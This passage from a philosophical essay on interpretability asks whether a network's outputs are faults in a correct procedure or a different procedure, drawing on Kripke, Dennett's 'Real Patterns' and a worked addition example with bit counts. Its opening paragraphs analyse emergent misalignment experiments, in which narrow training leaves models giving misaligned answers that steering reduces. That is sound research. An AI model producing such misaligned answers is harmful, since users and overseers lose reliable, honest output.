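Steering roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers, so something inside the model related to honesty influences how often it misbehaves. But the figures don't fit a simple alternation between the old character and a bad one. If alignment scores run from 0 to 100, and 59.3% of answers still came from the old character with its average of 98.7, the overall average would be at least 58.5, even if every misaligned answer scored 0. The actual average was 45.2, so the training must also have worsened the answers that didn't count as misaligned.

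The rate also depends on the question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment is broad but uneven. A model's activations on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterward. A rate of 40% could therefore combine some questions that nearly always produce misaligned answers with others that almost never do, rather than reflect a similar chance on every question.

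A feature that controls the rate of misaligned answers could also work in two ways. It could act like a switch, so that one character writes the whole answer, or like a dial that makes harmful words slightly more likely throughout. Raising it would increase the rate either way. An investigator could check whether the feature's strength falls into two separate groups across many answers, and whether misaligned answers to linked questions occur together in the same text, as they should if the rules compete. Without such evidence, two characters are only a plausible explanation.

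### One mechanism, two descriptions

So far, each finding about a mechanism has made it easier to explain an error. But researchers could only say that something went wrong inside the network by comparing what it did with a task. Nanda and colleagues could treat the activity outside the five frequencies as interference because they knew the task was modular addition. Without a known task, one can describe the same weights as a correct procedure with faults or as a different procedure without faults, as with Kripke's machine that fell from the sky.

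Finding a representation of addition doesn't settle this. Yetman points out that a person can reliably get lost with an accurate map of Toronto, for instance by always holding it the wrong way round. A network could similarly contain an accurate signal for a carry and use it to subtract 1 from the next column. The representation would be correct, but it wouldn't determine whether the subtraction was a mistake. Queloz and Beckmann's definition has the same gap, because it requires sound circuitry to meet a "correctness standard" that comes from the task.

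A defender of the procedure view could reply that training supplies the standard. The network has a circuit for modular addition because training rewarded correct totals, so the circuit's purpose is to produce them, as a heart's purpose is to pump blood. This reply works well for Nanda and colleagues' network, whose training sums were all correct, but less well for a language model trained on text in which people sometimes wrote 115. Either way, the standard comes from the network's history and can't be read from the weights alone. Two networks with identical weights could have different purposes if engineers had trained them for different tasks.

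### Dennett on noisy patterns

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) explains how two descriptions of the same behaviour can both be good ones. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. He illustrates this with pictures made of black and white dots, which all have the same pattern of bars but different amounts of random noise. Describing a picture as "bars, with these exceptions" takes less space than listing every dot, as long as there aren't too many exceptions.

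Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same data. Each treats part of the other's pattern as noise. One may prefer a simple pattern with a lot of noise, and the other a more complicated pattern with less. Both can make money by betting on what comes next. Dennett uses the example to illustrate his view that two accounts of what a person believes could differ in this way, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact that makes one of them right.

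A record of sums can have the same feature. Suppose a model answers 100 sums of two numbers below 100. It correctly answers all 60 sums that need no carry. The other 40 need one carry, from the units, and the model gives the correct total for 24 of them and drops the carry in 16. Jones says the model adds, with 16 exceptions, while Brown says it adds without carrying, with 24 exceptions.

We can measure the length of each description in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Listing all 100 answers separately takes about 764 bits, because each total could be any of 199 numbers. Given a rule, we only need to say which answers are exceptions, because every exception to one rule here follows the other.

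| Description | Exceptions | Bits to pick them out of 100 sums | Bits to pick them out of the 40 with a carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition, sometimes losing a carry | 16 | 60 | 36 |
| Carry-free addition, sometimes adding a carry | 24 | 76 | 36 |

Both descriptions are far shorter than the list, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test. Jones has fewer exceptions, and so a lower noise rate than Brown. But if both add that exceptions occur only in sums with a carry, their exceptions take equally long to specify, because choosing which 16 of the 40 sums lost their carry also determines which 24 kept it. Any remaining difference in length depends on how briefly each can state his rule, and carry-free addition is arguably the simpler of the two.

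Looking inside the network can settle the disagreement between Jones and Brown if they disagree about causes. Suppose an investigator finds a component that detects when the units add up to 10 or more and adds 1 to the tens, but is sometimes too weak to have an effect. Jones's description then matches the mechanism better. He can explain why all the exceptions involve a carry, since only a sum that needs a carry can lose one. Brown must either treat it as a coincidence that his noise adds exactly 1 only where a carry is needed, or accept that part of the network is carrying. If the investigator instead found two complete procedures and a switch between them, neither description would be right, and the model would have a mixture of rules.

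Knowing the mechanism helps less in deciding which answers are mistakes. Once the investigator knows every weight, she can calculate the exact probability of each answer, and neither Jones's exceptions nor Brown's are noise to her. The carry component gives her a reason to count a lost carry as a failure of that component, because its behaviour is hard to explain except as part of addition. She has no such reason with a network that has no carry component and always answers 28 to 19 + 19, because no part of it has failed to do what it usually does. If 28 is still a mistake, that is because the network was supposed to add, which she would have to learn from its training, its designers or its users.
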